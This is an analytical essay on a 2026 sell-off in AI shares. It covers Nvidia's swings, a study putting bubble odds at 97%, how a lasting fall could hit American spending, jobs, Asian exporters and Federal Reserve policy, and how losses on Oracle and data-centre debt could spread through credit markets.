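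Jensen Huang's return added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's value in a day (Hilotin, 2026, *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*). The shares gained about $39, roughly a third of the $114 they had lost since their record. AI customers hadn't agreed to pay more that day, so at least the part of the fall that the shares recovered probably had little to do with revenue. This is only a rough measure of the scandal's effect, because the investigations continued and investors may also have been responding to other news.

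About half of Nvidia's fall came before Huang resigned. The shares started the year at about $186 and were down 2.6% by 5 November, to about $182, which was 24% below their record. Nvidia alone also cannot explain the wider correction. It made up about 6% of the S&P 500, so its 14% drop on 20 November accounted for only about 0.8 percentage points of the index's 3.7% fall. Anthropic's newly listed shares also fell that day.

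### Interest rates, elections or AI?

On 5 November, AMD fell 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and the power-equipment maker GE Vernova 7.5%, according to the Associated Press's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Investors worried that expensive borrowing would slow the construction of data centres, and that Democratic election victories could lead governments to pause it. A slowdown or pause would reduce chip sales even if customers wanted more AI.

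Investors still rewarded strong earnings at some companies that faced the same interest rates and election results. AppLovin, which runs a marketing platform, rose 31% after reporting better revenue and profit than analysts expected, and Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, rose 7.1% on a strong profit. The AI shares fell further than the index, as they often do. A share that usually moves twice as far as the market would have lost 8.8% that day without any bad news of its own.

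The day before is more revealing, because Nvidia fell while the market had its best day in three months. Fear of higher interest rates should have hurt most other shares too. The threat of limits on data centres explains Nvidia's fall better, although one day is weak evidence.

Investors were still worried about interest rates in December. The yield on ten-year American government bonds reached 5.08% on 2 December, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). But seven of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose that day as investors moved money from technology into health care and other cheaper shares.

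The clearest sign of doubts about revenue came on 4 December, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal targets for fourth-quarter revenue. Weak jobs figures led traders to expect fewer rate rises in 2027, which normally helps shares. Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported during trading that most American shares were rising while AI shares pulled the index down. Shares in Oracle, which relied on OpenAI for about half its signed orders, fell to their lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

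Even that day's falls had a second possible cause, a report by the news site Semafor that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late. Nvidia fell after the report, which may have unsettled investors in other AI companies. OpenAI's targets are also private, so missing them could mean growth of 30% instead of 40%, or something much worse.

### Did orders or sales change?

If AI revenue really is going to disappoint, orders, rents and customers' spending should eventually show it. So far the evidence is mixed.

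| Measure | Latest change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to 25 October | Up 20% on the previous quarter |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, third quarter | Up 48% on the previous quarter |
| Rent for Nvidia's B200 chip, November | Up 10.9% |
| AI spending by businesses in Ramp's data, October | Up 1.65% |
| Spending on paid use of large models, November | Up 8%, after 40% in October |
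| OpenAI's revenue, fourth quarter | Behind internal targets |

The strong figures come mostly from suppliers, and the weak ones from closer to the final customer. Hyperscalers order chips long before customers use them, so a slowdown in customer demand could take months to affect Nvidia's sales. In late October, Google and Amazon still expected to raise capital spending in 2027, but that was before the worst of the falls in American shares. Their next results will give a better idea of whether higher borrowing costs and lower share prices have changed those plans.

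So far, the evidence suggests that revenue is growing more slowly, not falling. Revenue was already far too low to repay the planned investment when share prices reached their record in October, so the later falls are weak evidence of a new shortfall.

### Were the shares in a bubble?

A bubble exists when an asset's price is far above its intrinsic value, but it can be hard to tell when one exists, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026). A share's intrinsic value depends on future profits, which nobody can observe.

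People who see a bubble point to prices that are high by historical standards. In late 2025 the S&P 500 cost 23 times the profits analysts expected for the coming year. The Shiller ratio, which compares share prices with average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years, passed 40 for the first time since the dot-com boom. The economist Paul Krugman thinks AI shares were probably in a bubble, but in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026) he says he is less confident than he was about American housing in 2005, because AI is a radically new technology and may not follow past patterns.

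Peter Oppenheimer, Goldman Sachs's chief equity strategist, has argued that real profit growth supports the large AI companies' share prices. Nvidia's record share price, for example, was about 25 times its annualised profit per share, and its November low was about 13 times, assuming it has about 24 billion shares and keeps half its revenue as profit. By comparison, Cisco's shares cost more than 100 times its profit per share in 2000.

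Oppenheimer is right about the multiple, but Nvidia's profit may not last. It depends on hyperscalers and labs that are spending more on AI than they yet earn from customers. If they halved their orders and Nvidia's profit fell by half, the record share price would have been 50 times that lower profit. Nvidia's shares could therefore be in a bubble without an unusually high multiple, because profits are temporarily high.

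### What does a 97% chance of a bubble mean?

In November, economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge put the probability that AI was in a financial bubble in September 2026 at 97%. Marco Grotteria, Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis based their estimate on the history of financial journalism, using language models to go through some 796,000 articles from The Economist, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. About 468,000 discussed financial markets in some depth, and the models scored these for signs of a bubble and for how intense the speculation sounded.

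The economists then fed the scores into three statistical models that weighted them differently. The 97% estimate came from a dynamic factor model, which looks for a common movement behind many separate signals. The other two models gave about 40%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026), so the answer depends heavily on the choice of model. The Swedish report *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (Techkoll, 2026) says the study examined 22 bubbles in ten countries, which is a small number for choosing between models.

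The study estimates the probability of a crash separately from these figures. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major collapse within six months. Collapses followed only 5.7% of the time, according to *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, so journalists overstated the risk by a factor of about 3.5. The implied risk never fell below 12%, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Roush's *Business journalists and bubbles* (2026), so it was always at least twice the actual average.

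Warnings can still be useful if they grow louder before a crash. "The press cries wolf all the time. But sometimes, the wolf does come," Grotteria said. For example, loud warnings might come before 90% of crashes but also occur in 10% of other periods. Out of 1,000 six-month periods, 57 end in a crash. Loud warnings would occur in 51 of those and 94 of the others. A loud warning would then raise the chance of a crash from about 6% to 35%.

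Sputnik reports that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40–50%. Hindsight may explain part of that record. The modern text used to train a language model may describe the collapse of railway shares in the 1840s, which could affect how the model interprets articles from that time. The articles used to build the index also end in 2013, so they don't cover the AI boom, although the economists extended the index to 2026.

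London Business School headlined its article on the study, Grotteria and Othen (2026), *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, which goes further than the 97% figure justifies. The figure describes September, before American shares peaked, but the school published the article on 25 November, after most of the fall. The study also doesn't measure what customers pay for AI. Journalists write more about bubbles when share prices soar, so their warnings partly reflect the same prices that investors are trying to judge.

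## What would a lasting fall do to spending, jobs and trade?

If companies halved their AI investment and American shares permanently lost a fifth of their value, the United States would lose roughly 2% of a year's output. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the American economy to grow 2.3% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so a loss of that size would almost stop growth. Taiwan and South Korea, which export much of the AI equipment, could lose more in proportion to their size.

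### Investment

AI investment adds to American output only when it pays for something Americans make. Van Nieuwerburgh expects this investment to average about 3.6% of GDP between 2025 and 2032. If it halved, spending would fall by 1.8% of GDP. If half the money goes on imports, American output would drop directly by 0.9%, or about $290 billion a year.

Half is a reasonable guess for the import share. Computing equipment makes up about 68% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, so if three-quarters of that equipment comes from abroad, imports are just over half of the total. The American share may be higher, because part of the price of a server from Taiwan returns to Nvidia as profit. Current spending is about 2.5% of GDP, which is lower than the forecast average, and halving it today would reduce output by about 0.6%.

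Growth would slow even if companies only stopped raising their spending. On Vanguard's figures, hyperscalers' capex will rise by over $300 billion in 2027, or about 1% of American GDP. Without that increase, growth would be about half a percentage point lower after subtracting imports. The actual effect would be somewhat smaller, because the companies also build abroad and part of the planned increase reflects higher memory prices. The IMF's forecasts already include some of this slowdown, because the IMF assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate.

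Imports also explain why economists disagree about how much AI has added to growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up only 4% of GDP. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025 as a whole. When a company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, which leaves GDP unchanged. Furman counted only the addition, and his category also includes computers and software not used for AI.

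Hatzius's method is the better way to estimate what America would lose if companies cancelled orders for servers, but it works poorly for cancelled buildings and power lines, whose construction mostly employs people in America.

### Household wealth

People tend to spend less when their savings lose value, which economists call the wealth effect. A common estimate is that yearly spending falls by 3 cents for each dollar lost. American shares lost about $3.2 trillion on 5 November 2026. If that loss lasted, shareholders would spend about $96 billion less a year, or 0.3% of GDP. Foreigners own roughly a fifth of American shares, so Americans would account for about $77 billion of that cut.

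*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) provides some of the best evidence for the 3 cents. It compares parts of the United States where people own many shares with parts where people own few. When share prices rose, employment and pay grew faster where people owned more shares, but only in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants. From this, the paper estimates that people spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. The comparison is persuasive because trade at a town's restaurants can't drive national share prices. The estimate may still understate how much people cut spending in a crash, when they also fear for their jobs.

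A 4.4% fall that costs $3.2 trillion implies that American shares were worth about $73 trillion beforehand. The table applies the 3-cent rule to larger falls from that level.

| Lasting fall in American shares | Loss to American owners | Cut in yearly spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.8 trillion | $175 billion | 0.5% |
| 20% | $11.6 trillion | $350 billion | 1.1% |
| 40% | $23.3 trillion | $700 billion | 2.2% |

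Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, published a similar estimate in The Economist in October 2025. She calculated that a crash as severe as the dot-com one would destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth and cost investors outside the United States another $15 trillion or more. American consumer spending growth would fall by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two, before counting any fall in investment. Her figures imply that American households would cut spending by 3 to 4 cents for each dollar they lost, so her estimate relies on much the same rule as the table.

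The effect also depends on who owns the shares. The richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, according to the Federal Reserve. A rich family can lose $100,000 without changing what it buys, which is one reason the wealth effect is only a few cents in the dollar. But the top tenth of earners also account for about half of consumer spending, according to a 2025 estimate by Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm. If they spent 4% less, total consumer spending would fall by 2%. Moody's figure may well be too high, because in the government's household survey, the top *fifth* account for only about 40% of spending. If the top tenth's share is a quarter, the same cut would lower total spending by 1%.

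The autumn's losses may have done less damage than the rule implies. They mostly erased gains from earlier in 2026, and people who hadn't started spending those gains have little reason to cut back now. The wealth effect usually takes a year or two to build, so a quick recovery in share prices would prevent most of it.

### Jobs

Construction workers would probably lose their jobs first. A large data centre needs thousands of builders and electricians for a few years but far fewer people once it is open. If companies started no new sites, contractors would run out of work as they finished the existing ones. Makers of transformers, turbines and cooling equipment have long order books, so their lay-offs would come later. AI labs and start-ups that rely on new money from investors would have to cut staff quickly, while hyperscalers could pay their engineers with income from their other businesses.

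Economists often use a rule of thumb called Okun's law to estimate job losses from lost output. In the United States, each 1% of lost output adds about half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. By this rule, a 0.9% loss from lower investment would put about 770,000 more people out of work. A 2% loss, which also includes the cut in household spending, would add one percentage point to the rate, or about 1.7 million unemployed people.

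Many of the people who lost work would have no connection with AI. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that a 20% rise in share prices increases total hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years, if the central bank doesn't respond. If a fall of that size had the opposite effect, the lost hours would equal about 1.1 million jobs, mainly in shops, restaurants and other local services.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also expects job losses if AI investment falls. The Business Standard's *OECD cuts 2026 global growth forecasts over Mideast war fallout* reports a warning in June from the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta. He said that if the war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies for long, lower investment, "including in energy-intensive AI", would probably raise unemployment.

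A bust might save some jobs that AI would otherwise have replaced. But Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD has so far found no evidence that AI has reduced overall employment, so there are few lost jobs to win back. People could also keep using the models that already exist.

### Trade

Much of what America spends on imported AI equipment is income for Asia, so a fall in that spending would reduce Asian incomes rather than American output. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. The exporters therefore depend on spending decisions in two countries, and in the United States a handful of companies make those decisions.

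Taiwan's exports are worth about 70% of its GDP, and most of them are electronics. South Korea exported about $173 billion of chips in 2025, or roughly 9% of its GDP, and memory prices have risen steeply since then. Some of the value of these exports goes to foreign suppliers of machines and parts, so only the rest is domestic income. If a country's AI exports were worth 20% of GDP and imported inputs made up 40% of their value, a one-quarter fall in orders would cut exports by 5% of GDP and domestic income by 3%. That is more than three times the direct loss in the American example, even though orders fall only half as steeply.

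For South Korea, the price of memory chips matters as much as the number it sells. If the price halved and factories shipped as many chips as before, real GDP would hardly change, because statisticians measure it at constant prices. But Samsung and SK Hynix would earn far less, the government would collect less tax, and Korea could buy fewer imports with the same exports. Korean growth figures could therefore understate the severity of a memory slump.

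A bust would also weaken some of the countries that have kept the world economy growing. By the IMF's count, 32 economies now produce 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in its April forecast. The strongest depend little on imported energy and have close links to the AI hardware trade, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that strong AI investment offset an energy shock that kept oil above $100 a barrel. Poor countries that import energy and sell little AI equipment have missed most of this boom. They would lose little AI trade in a bust, and might gain if weaker world demand made oil cheaper.

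### What the published scenarios assume

In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a market correction caused by disappointing AI profits would cut world growth by about 0.4 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (IMF, 2026) also models a shock to commodity and bond markets, which could easily happen alongside a correction.

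The OECD published a harsher scenario on 4 December, in which energy prices stay high and AI shares cause a stock market crash. World growth would be 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026). The OECD's main forecast is 3.3% in both years, so growth would fall to 2.6% and then 2.7%. Scarpetta called this "a pretty doom and gloom scenario" and said the OECD did not expect it, according to Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (2026).

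Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg, modelled a 20% fall in American shares together with a sharp rise in uncertainty, higher borrowing costs for companies and a temporary halt to data centre investment. This combination would leave world GDP 1.3%, or $1.6 trillion, lower in the first year and nearly stall American growth, according to 第一财经's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？OECD这么估算* (2026), a Chinese news report. The losses could be larger if banks got into trouble.

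| Scenario | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026 | AI-led market correction | World growth 0.4 points lower |
| OECD, December 2026 | High energy prices and an AI-led share crash | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027, 0.6 in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | American shares fall 20%, credit costs more, data centre investment pauses | World GDP 1.3% lower in the first year |
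| Gopinath, October 2025 | A crash as severe as the dot-com one | American GDP growth about 2 points lower, from household spending alone |

Losses in the OECD's scenario take two years to reach the level that Bloomberg's scenario reaches in one, even though the OECD adds an energy shock. The halt in data centre investment probably explains much of the difference. The OECD's figure is hard to use as an estimate for an AI bust, because high energy prices cause an unknown part of the loss.

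Bloomberg's result for the United States is close to that of the simple calculations, in which a 0.9% loss from investment and a 1.1% loss from household spending would lower growth from 2.3% to about 0.3%. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the simple calculations omit two effects that work in opposite directions. Household spending would take longer than a year to fall by the full amount, but higher borrowing costs and lay-offs would make the first year worse.

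The case for studying combined shocks is fairly strong. The Bank of England warned in its November *Financial Stability Report* (Bank of England, 2026) that several weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause trouble at once. Its reasons included higher interest rates, rising government debt, and closer links between AI companies and their lenders.

### The mild recession of 2001

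The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the recession of March to November 2001 was one of the mildest in modern American history, with output falling by less than 0.5%. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates 11 times that year, Congress sent taxpayers rebates, and house prices kept rising.

The job market took much longer to recover. Unemployment rose from 4.3% at the start of the recession to 6.3% in June 2003, well after output had begun to grow again. The number of jobs didn't return to its early 2001 level until 2005.

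| | 2000–01 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of American shares | About 1.4 times GDP | About 2.3 times GDP |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | Cut from 6.5% to 1.75% | 4–4.25%, and rising |
| Federal budget | Surplus of about 2% of GDP in 2000 | Deficit of about 6% of GDP |
| Federal debt owed to investors | About a third of GDP | About the same as GDP |

*Approximate figures.*

The main reason to expect a worse result this time is that American shares are worth more relative to GDP (first row). A 40% fall in all of them would have destroyed wealth worth 56% of GDP in 2000, but would destroy 92% now. The other rows suggest that the government would find it harder to respond.

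Unlike many telecom companies in 2000, however, the biggest builders today have other profitable businesses, and their long-term commitments would probably make their spending fall more slowly. A slower fall would spread the damage over time but might not reduce it.

### Can the Federal Reserve cut rates?

Central banks usually respond to a slump by lowering interest rates, which makes it cheaper to buy a house or expand a business. But in September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time in three years, to 3.75–4% (Rogers, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*, 2026). It left the rate unchanged in October, though two officials, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted another rise (Central Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026). The minutes of the October meeting showed broad support for raising rates further (EconoTimes,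 *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance*, 2026).

On 9 December, after the worst of the falls in AI shares, Federal Reserve officials voted unanimously to raise their key interest rate to 4–4.25%. Nine of them expected two more rises in 2027 and eight expected at least three, according to Marketplace's *Federal Reserve lifts key interest rate, despite Trump’s pressure* (2026). President Trump wants rates of 1% or less. But the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said in August that its "predominant focus right now should be on prices", according to Paoletto's *What latest Fed rate hike means for your mortgage, credit cards* (2026). The IMF doesn't expect underlying American inflation to return to 2% until the middle of 2028.

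These forecasts could change quickly. In November 2000 the Federal Reserve still considered inflation the greater danger, but seven weeks later it cut rates by half a point between scheduled meetings. It now has about four points to cut before its rate reaches zero, almost as much as it cut in 2001. Inflation limits how far it can cut. A bust would help bring inflation down by lowering demand, but it wouldn't reopen oil routes in the Middle East. If energy kept prices rising while companies were laying people off, officials would have to choose which problem to tackle first.

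Interest-rate cuts may also help households less than they did in 2001. Millions of Americans refinanced their mortgages at lower rates in the early 2000s. Many current owners still have fixed rates below 4% from 2020 and 2021, so a fall in mortgage rates from 7% to 6% would not reduce their payments. It would save someone taking out a new 30-year mortgage of $300,000 about $200 a month.

Market interest rates might fall even without a cut by the Federal Reserve. The Bank of England points out that AI investment increases the demand for capital, which may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If AI companies borrowed less, other borrowers could borrow at lower rates. But lenders frightened by losses might still charge risky companies more, even as rates on safe government bonds fell.

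### Public money and cheaper computing

Governments can replace some of the lost spending. Some of this happens automatically, because people who lose their jobs pay less tax and can claim benefits. To offset a 2% loss of American output dollar for dollar, the federal government would need about $640 billion a year in extra spending or lost taxes. At an interest rate of 5%, each year's borrowing would add $32 billion to its annual interest bill. It could probably borrow the money, but bond yields in several rich countries are already near their highest in almost two decades, and the Bank of England warns that rising debt leaves governments less able to respond to new shocks.

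Households also have less to fall back on. The OECD reports that many have been drawing on their savings to keep up their spending, while governments have already spent heavily to protect people from high energy prices.

If AI companies cut their spending, electricians could work on houses and factories instead, and power stations could supply other customers. Furman estimated, very roughly, that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere as the boom did. Growth like that would considerably reduce the damage from a bust, but not at once, because builders can't turn a half-finished data centre into flats, and a factory planned in response to cheaper power takes years to open.

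Cheaper computing would help companies that use AI. The OECD finds early evidence that AI data centre infrastructure costs 20% less than in 2023, after allowing for better performance, and that the computing power a dollar buys in advanced AI chips has grown by 49% a year. A glut would lower prices further. But the OECD warns that if investors lose confidence, companies may delay or abandon planned data centres, which would leave less computing available later.

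The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2–0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. At that pace, the gains would take three to ten years to match a 2% loss of output. Fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and most companies that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their work around it.

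## Could losses on AI debt become a credit crisis?

An AI bust would cause a much deeper recession if it made lenders refuse loans to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Losses on AI debt would probably be far smaller than the mortgage losses of 2008. Credit could still become scarce for a time, because lenders might not know which borrowers and funds were in trouble.

### Why debt can do more damage than shares

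A company must pay interest on its debt on fixed dates and repay or refinance the loan when it falls due, but it owes its shareholders nothing if its shares halve in value.

Suppose a developer earns $60 million a year in rent from a data centre and owes $700 million at 6%. It pays $42 million in interest and keeps $18 million. By the time the loan falls due, lenders have become nervous about AI and want 9%. Interest on a new loan of the same size would be $63 million, more than the rent, so the developer could default even though its tenant had paid all its rent.

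Lenders that have borrowed may also have to sell loans quickly. Suppose a private credit fund holds $150 million of loans and has borrowed $60 million from a bank that lends at most 40% of their value. If the loans lose 10% of their value, the fund must sell $10 million of them and repay the bank to get back to the limit. The sale lowers the price of similar loans at other funds, which may then have to sell too.

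### From an AI lab to an insurer

Project Jupiter, a campus under construction in New Mexico, illustrates who would lose money, and in what order, if an AI lab stopped paying. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* reports that OpenAI will use the campus and Oracle will own the chips, and projects a cost of $66.3 billion by the end of 2028. Oracle will rent the site for 18 years, according to Cleanview. *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reports that this commitment helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from about 20 banks.

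If chips make up about two-thirds of the cost, as at Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, they cost Oracle about $45 billion, and the site costs about $21 billion. By the repayment formula, the site's owners and lenders need about $2.2 billion a year in rent to earn 8% over 18 years, and Oracle needs about $12 billion a year to earn 10% on the chips over five years. To cover both, OpenAI would have to pay Oracle about $14 billion a year, plus running costs.

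If OpenAI stops paying and Oracle finds other customers at 60% of the price, Oracle loses $5.6 billion a year, nearly a fifth of its current earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The banks lose nothing yet, because Oracle still owes the rent.

The banks are in danger only if Oracle fails as well. American bankruptcy law would then let Oracle cancel the lease and would limit the landlord's claim to three years' rent. Suppose the site sells for $12 billion and the landlord recovers nothing from Oracle. Suppose also that a private fund has bought $600 million of the banks' loans, using $360 million from investors and $240 million borrowed from another bank.

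| Who | Money put in | Money recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's owners | $3 billion | 0 | 100% |
| All the site's lenders | $18 billion | $12 billion | 33% |
| The private fund, one of those lenders | $600 million | $400 million | 33% |
| The bank that lent to the fund | $240 million | $240 million | 0 |
| The fund's investors | $360 million | $160 million | 56% |
| An insurer, one of those investors | $90 million | $40 million | 56% |

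An insurer with $1 billion of its own capital would lose 5% of it, which is serious but far from enough to bankrupt it. The fund's bank would lose money only if the loans lost more than 60% of their value. One default therefore does less damage at each step, and a crisis would require many defaults at once.

The same institution could also suffer several of these losses. An insurer might own Oracle's bonds, part of the site's loan and a stake in the private fund. The European Central Bank has warned that rapid growth in private credit for AI would threaten the euro area's insurers and pension funds in particular, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

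### Oracle's narrow margin

Oracle is the weakest of the big data centre builders. Its debt of $129.5 billion in May was about 4.3 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each owed less than one year's earnings. In *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, Ranganathan also reports about $260 billion of data centre leases that Oracle didn't yet have to count as debt.

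S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB− in July and admitted that it had underestimated how much the AI business would cost. According to PPC Land, S&P had expected Oracle to spend $60 billion in the financial year to May 2027, but Oracle now plans to spend $90–95 billion. S&P could cut the rating again, to junk, if Oracle's debt stays above 4.5 times its earnings by S&P's own measure. S&P expects the ratio to peak at 4.4, so earnings just over 2% below its forecast would take Oracle past the limit, though one bad year might not be enough for a downgrade.

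The leases worry S&P because they last 15 to 19 years, while Oracle's customers sign for five years at most. If the $260 billion in rent is spread evenly over 17 years, Oracle will still owe over $180 billion when five-year contracts that began with the leases run out. It would then need to renew those contracts or find new customers, at whatever price computing sells for by then.

In September Oracle sent Project Jupiter's developer a force majeure notice, invoking a clause that excuses or delays payments because of events outside a company's control. New Mexico's land commissioner had rejected part of the plans during the summer. The notice doesn't cancel the lease. Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if the planned 2028 opening is delayed, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Oracle says the project is still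 on schedule.

The notice could reassure Oracle's bondholders, because it might save Oracle from paying for a building it can't use. But it is bad news for the site's lenders, because the developer would have no rent to cover the interest on $18 billion, which at 7% is about $1.3 billion a year.

After news of the notice, Oracle bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar, Peck reports. A bond can trade that low even if everyone expects full repayment. For example, a 29-year bond that pays 6% a year is worth almost 78 cents on the dollar if buyers want an 8% annual return.

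In November the Dutch bank ING was reportedly auctioning about a dozen data centre loans worth $500 million, including a $25 million piece of the Jupiter loan, with bids due on the 19th (Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*). Banks usually sell such loans quietly, one at a time. But ING might only have wanted to reduce its lending to the industry, and nobody had said that any of the borrowers was in trouble.

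Oracle can still raise money. According to Ehsan, it sold $20 billion of shares and bonds in early November. Its interest bill of $1.4 billion a quarter is less than a fifth of its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, but the bill has risen 55% in a year.

### What would happen if Oracle became junk?

Many insurers, pension funds and bond funds limit how much junk debt they can own, so a downgrade to junk can force them to sell. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of American investment-grade companies, more than any other company outside finance, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. If Oracle were downgraded to junk, the American junk bond market, worth roughly $1.5 trillion, would have to absorb bonds equal to about a thirteenth of its size. Prices of other junk bonds would probably fall as investors sold them to buy Oracle's.

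One more cut by S&P wouldn't by itself cause all those sales, because Bloomberg's index uses the middle rating from the three main agencies, and in August both Moody's and Fitch still rated Oracle two notches above junk. A cut would still be costly, though. Ranganathan reports that the terms of $14 billion of debt for a Michigan campus and the interest rate on a separate $10 billion credit line both depend on Oracle's rating.

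### How to read a CDS price

The price of credit default swaps (CDS), which insure investors against a borrower's default, shows how worried investors have become about Oracle. On 4 December, five-year CDS on Oracle's debt cost a record 384.87 basis points a year, or about 3.85% of the amount insured, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. At that price, insuring $10 million of bonds cost about $385,000 a year.

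A rough formula turns the price into a chance of default:

yearly chance of default = yearly price / share of the debt lost in a default

Traders often assume that lenders would lose 60% of what they are owed in a default. Dividing 3.85% a year by that 60% gives a 6.4% chance of default each year, or about 28% over five years.

| Date in 2026 | Price in basis points | Yearly cost for $10 million | Implied chance of default in five years |
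|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July, Oracle (赵) | 198 | $198,000 | 15% |
| About 1 August, Oracle (Ranganathan) | 215 | $215,000 | 17% |
| 4 December, Oracle (BriefTea) | 385 | $385,000 | 28% |
| About 1 August, Oracle's peers (Ranganathan) | 80 | $80,000 | 6% |

These chances are almost certainly too high. Sellers of protection want a profit for taking the risk, and a bank that has lent to an Oracle data centre may pay extra to reduce its exposure. Some investors also buy Oracle swaps as a bet against AI in general. Historically, only about 3% of companies with Oracle's rating have defaulted within five years. The change in the swaps' price is more informative than its level, and the price nearly doubled in less than five months.

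The December record came on the day of the reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% behind its target for the quarter. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% that day. Oracle now pays an average of roughly 4.3% on its debt, so replacing $10 billion of it at 8.47% would add over $400 million to its annual interest bill. Rising market rates can therefore weaken Oracle even if its business doesn't change, but only gradually, as old bonds fall due.

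### What the BIS compared with 2008

The BIS's *I. Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its June annual report, describes how an AI bust could reach other borrowers. If returns disappoint, investors withdraw funding and hyperscalers order less. The hyperscalers' suppliers then lose income and struggle to pay their debts. Construction and engineering contractors are especially at risk because their finances are weak.

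Falling share prices could then spread the problem beyond AI. If a company owns assets worth $100 and owes $60, its lenders have a cushion of $40. If the assets turn out to be worth $75, the cushion shrinks to $15, so lenders want more interest or refuse to lend.

Smaller companies may suffer most because many now borrow from private credit funds. Over the past five years, funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology, to about 15% of their portfolios. A fund that lost a fifth of that money would lose only 3% of its portfolio, but worried savers might withdraw much more, leaving the fund with less to lend to smaller companies. By June some funds open to ordinary savers had already sold assets to meet withdrawals, although their contracts didn't require them to.

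The BIS's comparison with 2008 was weaker than news reports made it sound. The BIS named two precedents for shares and corporate debt falling together, the 2008 crisis and March 2020, and wrote that a new fall "has the potential to be similarly disruptive". The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) described possible disruption comparable to the 2008 crisis. The damage from 2008 lasted for years, but in 2020 the Federal Reserve stepped in within weeks and large companies were soon borrowing record amounts. The BIS was also describing any sudden fall, including one caused by higher interest rates, and did not estimate the losses.

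### Is AI debt like mortgage debt?

The figures for 2008 in the table are approximate.

| | Before the 2008 crisis | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $11 trillion of American home loans, $1.3 trillion of it to risky "subprime" borrowers | Over $1.1 trillion of public debt, plus private loans |
| Lenders' own borrowing | Large investment banks held about $30 of assets for each $1 of capital | Listed American private credit funds can borrow at most $2 for each $1 from investors |
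| Banks' exposure | Mortgages, mortgage securities and promises to support off-balance-sheet funds | Loans to builders, and to the funds that lend to builders |
| Borrowers | Many households that couldn't afford their loans | Very profitable companies, but also labs and neoclouds that lose money |
| Opacity | Securities that few buyers understood | Private contracts that few outsiders can read |
| Collateral | Houses, which lost over a quarter of their value | Buildings, and chips that lose value every year |

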